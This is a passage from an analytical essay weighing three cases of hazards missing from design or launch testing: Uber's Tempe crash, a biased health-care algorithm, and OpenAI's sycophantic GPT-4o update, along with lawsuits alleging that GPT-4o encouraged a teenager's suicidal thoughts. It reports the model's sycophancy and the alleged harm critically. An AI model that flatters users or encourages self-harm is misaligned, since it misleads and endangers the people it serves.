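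These improvements don't show what the new tests achieved, because GPT-5 was a different model with different training, and OpenAI both designed the tests and reported the scores. Commercial pressure could have led to the April launch even if the scope had been wider. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, many users complained that they missed the old model, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

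Several families have blamed ChatGPT for far more serious harm. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that the company had rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI that November.

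The claims in these filings are allegations, not findings. The boy died on 11 April, two weeks before the rollout of the sycophantic update was complete, so that release can't have caused his death. His parents' case concerns how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o more generally. In its accounts of the April update, OpenAI admits that tests were missing and that the model behaved badly, but doesn't identify anyone the update injured.

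### How far the cases support a causal claim

Anyone who looks back at these cases already knows which hazard mattered. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and four possible outcomes. He also told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred. Those people judged that outcome more probable than the others did, and they judged the facts that pointed to it more relevant. This tendency, called hindsight bias, persisted in a further experiment even when people tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

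Hindsight bias could make the omission of jaywalkers seem more obvious than it was in 2017, when Uber's engineers had many other hazards to consider. The best protection against this bias is evidence from before the harm, which exists in all three cases: Uber's training for operators, the older research on spending on Black patients, and OpenAI's 2024 system card. This evidence shows that someone knew about each hazard, but not that it stood out from the others at the time.

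These cases also complicate the explanation that the hazard was "missing from the scope". In each case, the hazard appeared somewhere, such as in a training course or a research paper, but not in the part of the system or process that controlled the decision. Adding it to another general list might have changed nothing. It had to become a path the software could predict, a target for the algorithm or a test that could stop a launch. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials ignored warning signs, suggests that an organisation may also resist that step when it knows about a hazard but gives it low priority.

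Uber's self-driving cars, the ChatGPT update and the 737 MAX attracted attention because they went wrong, so they can't show how often such omissions cause harm. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times without killing anyone. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it withdrew only this one for sycophancy.

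Of the three cases, the health-care one best supports a causal claim. Changing only the target changed who would be selected, and the manufacturer found the same bias in a much larger set of patients. The result also depends little on hindsight, because anyone could have compared the scores with patients' illnesses before the study. The number of patients who became sicker because they didn't get a place remains uncertain.

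Tempe comes second. The car's records show, to a tenth of a second, how the software failed to predict the woman's path, and the simulations suggest that different designs would have avoided hitting her. But an attentive operator would probably have saved her too, and nobody tested the effect of changing the design only to account for jaywalkers.

The ChatGPT case is the weakest evidence of the three. OpenAI's admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy is credible because it reflects badly on the company, but OpenAI also chose to trust users' ratings over its testers' doubts when it launched the update. It could provide better evidence by running the withdrawn update through its newer sycophancy test and publishing the score. A score no worse than those of earlier versions would suggest that the update would have passed even if the original scope had included the test.
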